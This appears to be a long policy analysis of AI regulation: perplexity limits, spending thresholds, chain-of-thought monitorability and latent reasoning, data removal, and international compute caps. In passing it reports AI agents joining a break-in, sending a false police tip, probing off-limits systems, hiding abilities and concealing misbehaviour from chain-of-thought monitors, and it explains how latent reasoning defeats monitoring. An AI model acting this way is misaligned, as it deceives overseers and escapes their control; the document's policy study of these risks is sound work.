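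The most serious problem is that perplexity leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic's index gave them 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped it first, even though it scored 137 to o3's 149. If the threshold triggered testing instead, one set at GPT-4.5's loss would have let the more capable o3 through untested.

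Kaplan also objects that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z would assign it a probability of zero, and the logarithm in the formula would make the model's perplexity infinite on any passage containing a Z, yet the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones. They might also have to train the model further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. Some cases would be unclear, such as when a company switched to predicting several tokens at a time for ordinary technical reasons.

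Kaplan also fears that a limit on pre-training would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The OpenAI training run that rewarded agents for probing off-limits parts of the system also supports his concern.

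Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki himself had already raised. Two are comparisons between companies and progress outside pre-training. The third is that a perplexity figure doesn't show what a model can do. The fourth is that text is never perfectly predictable, so loss has a floor, and nobody knows how close models already are to it.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well, ECI scores still rose about 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed of the leading closed models, but if it held for them, a fixed limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Companies that could no longer improve pre-training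 would probably spend more on everything else, so the actual slowdown might be smaller.

Larsen and colleagues would still support the limit if a competent third party enforced it, because it would be a real standard that companies could later improve. Kaplan would track loss together with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests, since Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements". But Kaplan's evidence rules out perplexity as the only measure in a law. Regulators could still use it as an early warning that a stronger model is coming, before anyone has finished training it.

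### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers should regulate the companies that build the most advanced models instead of trying to pick out dangerous models. Ball wrote their paper with Ramakrishnan shortly before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A legislature could choose a different sum or count only spending on compute.

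They argue that many of the most serious risks don't come from any single model. If a company fails to protect a new training method, a foreign government could steal it and build powerful models of its own. An employee could sabotage the systems that secure the company's research. Managers could quietly abolish a committee meant to prevent such failures. Rules about the properties of models would not address any of these problems.

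Internal use raises similar difficulties. If a developer used an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, the danger would depend partly on the company's traders and its other software. Models can also become dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has it. Testers who examined each separately might find neither very alarming, but the company that owns both could connect them.

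The two writers compare AI developers to banks. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, because a pill normally doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks continuously, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. AI companies keep changing their models, the software around them and the safeguards, so in this respect they look more like banks.

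The Hugging Face break-in fits this argument, because poor isolation and missed warnings inside OpenAI contributed to it. A law covering the whole company could have set standards for isolation and internal reporting whether or not any model had crossed a threshold.

This approach also avoids some awkward definitions. A compute law has to specify whether an operation counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. A law that requires a safety report for each new model has to define "new", which is hard because developers constantly fine-tune and combine old models. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose that covered companies report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in anything they are training, storing or running. Measuring research spending has its own difficulties, such as deciding how much of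 a data center's cost counts as research when customers use the same machines.

A developer could try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, for example in banking and labor law. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be especially obvious in AI because so few companies are near the frontier.

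Deciding which companies to regulate doesn't settle how strictly to regulate them. The duties could be as light as publishing safety information or as heavy as the constant inspections at nuclear power plants, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between them. They think the main purpose of regulation for now should be to help the public and the government find out how large the risks are.

### Small companies with dangerous models

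The California working group called generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable". It used DeepSeek as its example of a small company with an influential and potentially risky model. At $2 per chip-hour, training DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $5.6 million, less than 1 percent of Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold. That figure leaves out salaries, experiments and the cost of earlier models, so the company's yearly spending was much higher, but the threshold could still easily have missed it.

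The working group also objects that ordinary measures of company size fit the AI industry badly. Anthropic and OpenAI had few employees for companies of their importance, while a huge manufacturer that was only trying out AI would look like a major developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause has less of this problem because it would count only spending on general-purpose AI, which would leave out the manufacturer and include Anthropic.

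*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares four kinds of threshold, each with a precedent from another field.

| Threshold based on | Example for AI | Precedent | When a developer can know the result | Working group's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Workplaces with 10 or fewer employees are partly exempt from keeping injury records | Before training | Generic versions generally undesirable |
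| The cost of building the model | Training compute | Factories need a permit above 100 or 250 tons of air pollution a year | Before training, as an estimate | Not to be used alone; best as a first filter |
| The model itself | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After development | Promising, but few tests are trusted yet |
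| Its impact | Number of commercial users | The EU's extra rules for online platforms with 45 million users | After deployment | Promising, but developers of open models may not know |

The working group advises lawmakers to start from the purpose of the law. If they want to protect startups, they can exempt small companies. If they want to prevent misuse, they should consider what models can do. If they are worried about widespread disruption, they should consider how many people depend on a model. The group also wants outsiders to be able to check which companies the law covers. Experience with an earlier AI law in New York suggests that many companies will decide a law doesn't apply to them if the decision is left to them.

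None of the four thresholds works well for a small company with a specialized, dangerous model. Suppose a firm of 30 people spends $20 million and trains a biology model that can make a virus more contagious. The firm is far below any sensible spending threshold, its model may be below a general compute threshold, and it has few users. A capability threshold would be based on the danger itself, but nobody would know the model had crossed it until someone tested it.

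Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they do not have a very good answer if such models become common. Strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation, so they would invest heavily in making essential services harder to attack. In a footnote, they also allow for a law that covers any developer, however small, whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities. A legislature could combine this with their spending threshold. Large developers would have to test routinely, and a regulator could step in elsewhere when a scientist, customer or employee reported something alarming. This would work for the 30-person firm only if someone noticed the danger before a criminal did.

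## Rules on architecture and training methods

A compute or spending threshold leaves developers free to choose their models' design. Some researchers want rules on the design itself, mainly to keep models' reasoning readable. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Developers read this text, called the chain of thought, to find out what a model is trying to do. It can reveal that a model is cheating on a test or hiding an ability, which the test score alone would not show. But some architectures would let a model reason at length without writing anything down, and governments may have to decide whether to allow them.

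### Why long reasoning passes through text

Suppose a transformer has 60 layers. To produce one token, the computer runs layers 1 to 60 in order. Layer 10 can use what the lower layers computed for this token and for earlier ones, but nothing that layer 40 computed. After layer 60, the software adds the new token to the text, and the computer starts again at layer 1 to produce the next one.

A conclusion from the top layers can therefore get back to the bottom layers only as text. If a problem takes 100 steps, each depending on the one before, and the model can do five steps in one pass through its layers, it needs at least 20 passes and has to write down its progress between them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) uses this argument to explain why a model that planned something complicated, such as stealing its own weights, would probably leave traces in its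 chain of thought. The paper's co-authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The architecture guarantees that the model uses the text, but not that people can understand it. A model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think today's models mostly don't, because pre-training teaches them to use words as people do. Models also write out reasoning they could have done silently, which helps developers catch misbehavior. But a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of safety when the model didn't need to write one.

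### Reasoning without text

A token carries little information. If a model chooses among 150,000 possible tokens, each choice carries at most about 17 bits. The model computes that choice from a list of perhaps 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 64,000 bits in total. Developers might get better results by feeding those numbers straight back into the model instead of reducing them to a token. Researchers call this latent reasoning, and its critics often call it neuralese.

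Coconut, a method from Meta, feeds the row of numbers from the model's final layer back in as the next input, in place of a token. The model can repeat this many times, and a person watching would see no text until the answer.

A looped transformer goes less far. It runs the same layers several times before it produces each token. Raschka, who explains language-model architectures for a general audience, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its 22 layers twice, which in effect makes it a 44-layer model without extra parameters. He considers much of the alarm about looping hype. That seems fair for two loops, because the model still has to write down any long reasoning, but a model that runs hundreds of loops per token might rarely need to.

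### OpenAI's Astra

*OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (The Information, September 1, 2026) reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, used "recurrent depth", another name for looping. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt had worked on the independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which relied heavily on reading the agents' chains of thought. He feared OpenAI would go on to build models that reasoned almost entirely in numbers.

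Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that OpenAI used looping. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki also committed the company to keeping the chain of thought interpretable. Several critics were justifiably relieved, since a model of that depth still has to write down most long reasoning.

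Greenblatt then asked whether OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops. Developers can't add layers to a finished transformer without a lot more training, but they may be able to run a looped transformer for more loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post that guesses Astra has three or four loops, gives the example of Huginn. This small research model was trained with an average of 32 loops but could use 64 after training.

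GPT-4 may also be the wrong comparison. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that OpenAI's more recent models may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. Even a doubling might matter. In one set of experiments cited in the post on Astra, models with 1.3 times as many layers could do tasks twice as long without writing anything. At that rate, doubling the depth would allow tasks about six times as long. The post's author has little confidence in the exact figure and expects extra loops to help less than extra layers.

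*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a post by MBaert, tested Astra on chains of simple arithmetic with no written reasoning. At a 50% success rate, Astra completed chains about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. The result shows that a modest figure for depth can accompany a large increase in silent reasoning, though it doesn't show that looping caused the increase.

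When OpenAI released Astra, it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than earlier ones. Tomek Korbak, who was then at the company, blamed a jump in intelligence, not the architecture. OpenAI's later study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), is less categorical. It found that better pre-training and "some architectural changes" improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

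draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also finds that models which predict text better can do more without written reasoning. If pre-training is the main cause, a ban on looping would have prevented little of the decline in Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the release, doubts this explanation because the decline was larger than the earlier trend would suggest. Outsiders can't settle the matter while OpenAI keeps the architecture secret.

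### Opaque serial depth

Pachocki's reply used an informal version of opaque serial depth, a measure that Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah at Google DeepMind had defined six months earlier in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). They describe a model as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and mark the points that people can read, such as tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that avoids these points. The length counts only steps that must wait for one another, not operations that the computer can do side by side.

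Their small example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its parameters, adds the products and sets any negative result to zero. Units in the first layer have only one input and so nothing to add, which leaves 2 steps, one to multiply and one to remove negatives. The second layer takes 4 steps: one to multiply all four inputs at once, two to add the products in pairs, and one to remove negatives. The output takes 3 steps, one to multiply and two to add. The depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If the software ran the network ten times in a row, each time feeding in the previous output, the depth would be 90 if those outputs were numbers that nobody could interpret, but still 9 if each were a readable word.

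For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the three researchers calculated a depth of at most 4,490. The next two figures in the table come from multiplying that number.

| Design | How results return to the first layer | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, with written reasoning of any length it supports | Only as text | 4,490 |
| The same model looped four times for each token | As numbers between loops, then as text | About 18,000 |
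| The same model with 1,000 steps of latent reasoning | As numbers | About 4.5 million |
| A model with an unreadable memory that it keeps between conversations | As numbers, for as long as people use it | No fixed limit |

These large differences make the measure attractive for regulation. Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, found no openly released model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000. A limit could therefore exclude long latent reasoning and still leave ordinary models room to grow. Mixture-of-experts models seem to be shallower than dense models of similar size, so a limit would not discourage that common design.

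The researchers at Redwood also tried to define what counts as readable. Under their definition, a model's written tokens qualify if pre-training taught it to produce text or other material that people understand, and if the developer hasn't added new symbols with no human meaning or trained the model to use words as a code for its internal numbers. A regulator could apply this definition to a company's plans before training starts. The drawback is that the tokens still qualify even if ordinary reinforcement learning turns the chain of thought into gibberish.

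A law would also have to specify the method of calculation. Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a model is usually impractical, so researchers calculate an upper bound on its depth. For Gemma 3 12B, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors got 8,754 by hand and 11,268 with an automatic calculator. If the legal limit were 10,000, the model's legality would depend on which method was used.

### From disclosure to prohibition

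The mildest option is to make companies report how much hidden reasoning their models can do. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks for figures on the depth of this reasoning, verified by outsiders. The figures would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including research prototypes that customers never see. Evaluators might be able to check them without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. Companies would also publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky and what evidence would change their minds.

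*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, instead proposes that companies report four indicators of how well monitoring works: whether the chain of thought is natural text, whether it reflects the model's reasoning, how much misbehavior a monitor detects, and how much the chain of thought helps the monitor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each leave some of these out, but each indicator has been reported by at least one of them, so companies can hardly call them impractical. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already has companies file their reporting on monitorability with the Commission's AI Office.

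The argument over Astra is a good reason for disclosure. For several hours, experts debated a possible safety emergency based on one anonymous source, and then on one sentence from OpenAI. Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then, compared this to arguing about a company's finances on social media instead of reading its audited accounts. He wants a law that lets independent experts examine architectures and report to the government and the public.

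Voluntary norms would rely on companies choosing to change what they build. Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning, "all else equal", until other methods give as much insight into a model. OpenAI, which helped found the forum, used looping eight months later. The wording leaves room for this, because a company can always say that all else was not equal. OpenAI has since promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to check a model's alignment, but it has not said where that limit is.

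Whether norms are enough depends on the "monitorability tax", a term Delaney, Guest and Araujo use in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) for the cost to a developer of keeping reasoning readable compared with the benefit to society. If readable reasoning made a model 2 percent more expensive to run, most companies could absorb the cost. If it doubled the cost, a company that kept its promise would lose customers to one that didn't. Delaney, Guest and Araujo think a high tax could call for domestic law or an international agreement. They want governments to prepare ways of verifying compliance now, since these would be useful whatever the tax turns out to be.

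A prohibition could take two forms. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* argues for banning any design in which a model passes its results back to itself in a form other than natural language. Such a rule is easy to state, and a company can't weaken it a little at a time. The alternative is a maximum depth, which would allow a few such loops but not hundreds.

Choosing the maximum is difficult. Fabien Roger of Anthropic once suggested that a model relies mainly on text if it never does more than 100,000 serial operations between readable words. He counted about 400 operations in one pass through GPT-3, so the limit would allow 250 loops. Redwood's formula gives about 8,000 for the same model, which would allow 12 loops. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute thinks both are probably too many. He asked experts on circuit complexity, who told him that a limit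 on depth is useful only if it is very low.

*Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) adds a legal argument for strictness: AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. The article begins with the summer's incidents, including one in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could explain why most of the agents had joined it, because the agents had written down their reasons. If the agents had used latent reasoning, a court would have had only their actions as evidence. A written record can also show that a developer had warning of a problem, which gives a careless company a reason to prefer a model that leaves no record. Governments require flight recorders in airliners partly so that the airline doesn't decide whether there will be evidence after a crash.

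### The case against restricting architectures

A restriction could make models worse or more expensive. Looping gets more performance out of a smaller model, and *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, by the writer of the post on Astra, accepts that latent reasoning is more powerful in the long run. The loss looks small at present, because latent steps must run one after another, which slows training, and nobody had made such models work at a large scale when that list appeared in 2025. According to a research survey that the same writer had an AI model compile, loop counts have fallen as looped models have grown, from 32 in Huginn to four and then two in larger models. A limit that allowed a few loops would therefore be a small burden on developers now. It would be much harder to introduce after companies had built their products around deeper models.

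Rivals who don't comply are a more serious problem. The research on looping is public, and a rule in one country would not stop a company in another from using it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, already has more depth per layer than a standard transformer, which Sheffield and colleagues find somewhat concerning. Companies have their own reasons to keep reasoning readable, because customers want agents they can trust and engineers need to find out what went wrong. But each company would suffer only part of the harm if its model escaped control, so these reasons are probably not enough.

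Any definition will also catch some harmless designs. Redwood's measure assigns a high depth to another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because of a long series of very small calculations. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. A categorical ban might also cover text diffusion models, which draft many tokens at once and revise them over several steps. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), Engels, McDougall and colleagues found that one such model from Google kept most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, though they warn that later ones might not. A regulator would need the power to grant exceptions, which companies could then lobby for.

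A depth limit could also miss agents that share unreadable numbers with one another, since some ways of sharing add little depth. The same limit could miss an ordinary model distilled from a latent-reasoning one. Sheffield and colleagues worry that the distilled model could pick up dangerous skills it would not have learned on its own, and they want companies to disclose this kind of distillation.

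Written reasoning may not reflect what the model does, either. Korbak and colleagues say that a chain of thought is an incomplete record and that a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down. A government that required written reasoning and then trusted it could have a false sense of security. Still, an incomplete record can be much better than none. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors did far worse when they saw only a model's actions and outputs than when they read its reasoning.

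A law could also keep developers on today's architecture after something better becomes available. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a way to translate a model's internal numbers into text. One copy of the model turns the numbers into a written explanation, another tries to recover the numbers from the explanation alone, and training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals. If methods like this became reliable, a latent-reasoning model might be easier to inspect than one that writes out its reasoning. They aren't yet reliable enough to replace reading the chain of thought, but a statute can last for decades. This is a good reason to give any prohibition an expiry date, or to exempt developers who show that their model is just as easy to monitor.

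### Testing whether people can follow the reasoning

Such an escape clause would turn the ban from a design standard into a performance standard, which specifies only the result. Regulators would need a test, and OpenAI has developed several. In one kind, the tester sometimes adds a hint to a question, and a monitor has to tell from the model's chain of thought whether the hint was there. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps a model took or some property of its answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and the code for OpenAI's scoring method, so outsiders can use them.

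The score is the share of bad cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches every bad case but clears no innocent ones, so it scores zero.

A performance standard of this kind has a large advantage over a ban on looping, because it would apply regardless of what made a model harder to monitor. If OpenAI is right that Astra became harder to monitor mainly because it was more intelligent, only a test would have caught the change. Micah Carroll, who works on these risks at OpenAI, wants companies to agree on a minimum standard.

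But nobody knows what the minimum should be, and monitoring tests, like capability tests, can't be run until at least part of the training is done. Opaque serial depth can be known before training starts, so it would work well as a trigger. A company planning an unusually deep model would have to notify the regulator, then pass the monitoring tests before using the model. That would give companies a reason to avoid the riskiest designs without requiring Congress or the European Parliament to decide how many loops are safe.

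### Rewarding reasoning that looks good

Training can make a model's chain of thought less reliable even if the company keeps a standard architecture. Researchers have found that a model penalized for writing about bad behavior in its chain of thought can learn to stop writing about it without stopping the behavior. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers, all else equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that OpenAI has committed not to put direct training pressure on the chains of thought of its leading models, even to make them shorter or easier to read.

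As a law, this norm might forbid any reward in training that depends on the content of the chain of thought. One difficulty is that training can also affect the reasoning indirectly. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give polite answers may also make its reasoning more polite. Companies can also train on the reasoning by accident, as Anthropic has disclosed it did with some of its models. The law would have to distinguish these cases from deliberate ones, and inspectors would need access to training code and records.

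A flat ban would also outlaw some helpful training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their final output. They didn't use a monitor's verdict as the reward, so the models had no direct incentive to fool one. The method improved monitorability in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after other training. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that correcting a model's reasoning step by step might make the model safer overall, even if it became somewhat harder to monitor. The law could instead forbid only rewards for hiding or omitting signs of misbehavior.

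A performance standard works less well here than for architecture. If a company must reach a certain monitoring score before it can sell a model, the easiest way to pass may be to train the model on similar tests until its reasoning looks right. The standard would then encourage the practice the norm is meant to prevent. Regulators could keep some tests secret, but a rule on the training itself also seems necessary. Transparency can backfire similarly. The Frontier Model Forum declined to recommend that companies publish chains of thought, because public embarrassment would push them to clean up the text.

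### Removing hazardous data

Governments could also require developers to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot did this voluntarily with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 after removing material on cyberattacks. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous version had scored 33 percent.

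Removing the data therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the earlier model. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which a model can learn from ordinary code, and no developer would want to leave that code out of training. Removing data may work better when the danger comes from a small body of specialist knowledge, such as how to make a particular pathogen spread more easily. Even then, an agent with internet access can look up some of the missing information.

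The method has one advantage for open-weight models. People who download a model can strip out its safeguards, but they can't add knowledge it never had without finding the material and training the model on it. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so this was one of the few safeguards that could survive the release. It would be more likely to delay a skilled attacker than to stop one.

A legal duty to remove material from training data would need a list of what to remove, and someone would have to decide whether to include computer security textbooks, which defenders learn from as well as attackers. Restrictions on American models had already hindered the staff defending Hugging Face, and a broad data rule could make this worse. In the United States, such a rule could also be challenged under the First Amendment.

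A performance standard would mostly work better than a rule requiring data removal. Kimi K3.1 Pro would satisfy a rule that required developers to remove cyberattack material, despite scoring 81 percent. It would fail a rule that set a maximum score of 50 percent, and Moonshot could then choose whether to remove more data, restrict access or find another method. For an open-weight model, testers should measure the score after a determined attempt to restore the missing skills, because criminals can attempt the same. The main reason to require data removal as well is that reliably removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model may mean training it again from the start, so a developer that expects to fail the test has to filter the data before training begins.

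## Limits on scale and on the speed of development

Rules on architecture would still let a developer train a model of any size as soon as it could pay for the chips. Supporters of caps think some training should not happen for now. Some want an international treaty that forbids large training runs. Others would let American companies keep training but limit how fast they can improve their models.

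### The argument for stopping

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for a treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Superintelligence means AI that is substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, and they think companies may build it before anyone knows how to control it. Nobody can say with confidence how a trained model will act in a situation unlike its training. In 2025 models still lied to users and exploited loopholes in their tasks, although developers were trying to stop them. Scher and colleagues doubt that companies that can't solve these problems will solve harder ones in time. The break-in at Hugging Face in summer 2026 supports their argument better than any example in their paper.

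Supporters of such limits also argue that some mistakes would be permanent. A model is a set of files, and even the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive. A government can order a company to delete a dangerous model, but it can't prove to a rival government that no copy survives. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it. Inspectors have a small number of huge sites to watch before training, but afterward they might have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy. Barnett lists developing such a model, releasing it and discovering more efficient training methods as almost impossible to reverse.

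Supporters of limits on scale also argue that compute is the easiest ingredient to restrict. People can copy data and methods for almost nothing, but AI chips are expensive, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest circuits, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favors a limit on compute over one on test results because tests can't find a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

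These papers share some authors. Barnett also worked on the draft treaty, and Koopmanschap on both of the others, so the papers' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been written independently.

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. But the value of a halt depends on how much it reduces that risk. A halt that gave researchers time to find reliable safeguards and cut the chance from 10 percent to 2 percent would justify enormous sacrifices. The case would be much weaker if secret projects carried on and the chance fell only to 9 percent. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that permits a longer one because nobody knows how long the research on safeguards will take.

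A version of their position has reached Congress. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports on a September bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The draft treaties are less absolute, since they describe conditions for lifting the ban.

### International caps

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains an early draft treaty of this kind. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the figures in several later proposals, including *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, and *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti wrote with colleagues the same year.

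| Proposal | Prohibited | Allowed with a license, monitoring or other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | Models above 10^24 FLOP; human-level AI at any scale | Models above 10^21 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | Training above 10^25 FLOP | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | Training above 10^27 FLOP; hardware above 10^19 FLOP/s | Training above 10^25 FLOP; hardware above 10^17 FLOP/s |
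| Aguirre, 2025 | Training above 10^27 FLOP; hardware above 10^20 FLOP/s | Training above 10^25 FLOP; hardware above 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Training above 10^24 FLOP; further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Training above 10^22 FLOP; clusters of more than 16 H100 chips |

The prohibited levels differ by a factor of 1,000. Aguirre's limit is close to the size of today's largest training runs, so it would hold models near their present scale. His limit on speed corresponds to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would take almost four months at full speed to perform 10^27 operations. Scher and colleagues would forbid new training runs far smaller than many that companies have already finished. DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2024, would exceed their limit.

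They chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because they expect better methods to make models of any given size more capable. They also point out that past arms treaties have set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

People could keep using existing models under this treaty, but developers could train them further only with small amounts of compute. Anyone planning a new training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. A run of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $14,000 on H100s rented at $2 an hour and running at 40 percent of their top speed. A French university would therefore need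 permission from Washington and Beijing for a fairly ordinary research project, unless the treaty's technical body had made an exception for that kind of work. The draft suggests exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

The limit of 16 chips is meant to make an illegal training run impractical on hardware that nobody inspects. At full speed, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so people could still do small unapproved runs without large facilities. Inspectors would also have to find any clusters that governments or companies had not declared.

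In most of these drafts, the compute limit is expected to change. Miotti's treaty provides for a conference in Geneva at least once a year, and its summary says the limits will need to come down as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could use broad capability tests to recalculate the limit. If a new model needed only half the compute to match an older one, for example, the panel could halve the limit. The tests would help set the limit but would not be used to judge whether any particular model was safe.

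### Limits on research into better methods

Better training methods would gradually weaken a cap on compute, as they do a threshold. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. At the lower rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match one that now needs 10^27 after a little more than six years. At the higher rate, it would take about 20 months. A treaty that limited only compute might therefore delay a given level of capability by a few years at most.

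For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. They admit that this is "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They worry about sudden gains in efficiency as well as the steady yearly ones. The transformer architecture reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate they cite. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that counting chips would be useless.

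The treaty's technical body would keep a list of approved methods, and training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only those. The list would cover architectures, training algorithms and ways of preparing data, but not prompting, which leaves a model's parameters unchanged. Governments would forbid work aimed at more capable general models while allowing narrower work. To check compliance, they would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

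Proponents of restricting AI research cite as a precedent the United States' existing limits on publishing some nuclear research. But a physicist with a forbidden idea for a bomb still needs uranium, whereas a programmer with a better training method may need only a few chips to try it. The method could also have many harmless uses. Barnett expects verification to be hard if researchers move to countries that refuse to cooperate, or if governments won't open their secret programs to inspectors.

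AI systems that do research make the problem worse, because restrictions on human researchers then cover less of the work. Scher and colleagues wrote that if a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. The American proposals of 2026 begin with this problem.

### Slowing companies at home

In late July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. A week later the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which describes four ways the United States could start with its own companies and calls them tentative.

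The simplest limit is a temporary pause on improving models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Another is to set minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for serving customers and 25 percent for safety research. Auditors would find it hard to decide whether a project was about safety, so companies would instead have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25 percent, including any work on more capable models they had tried to hide there.

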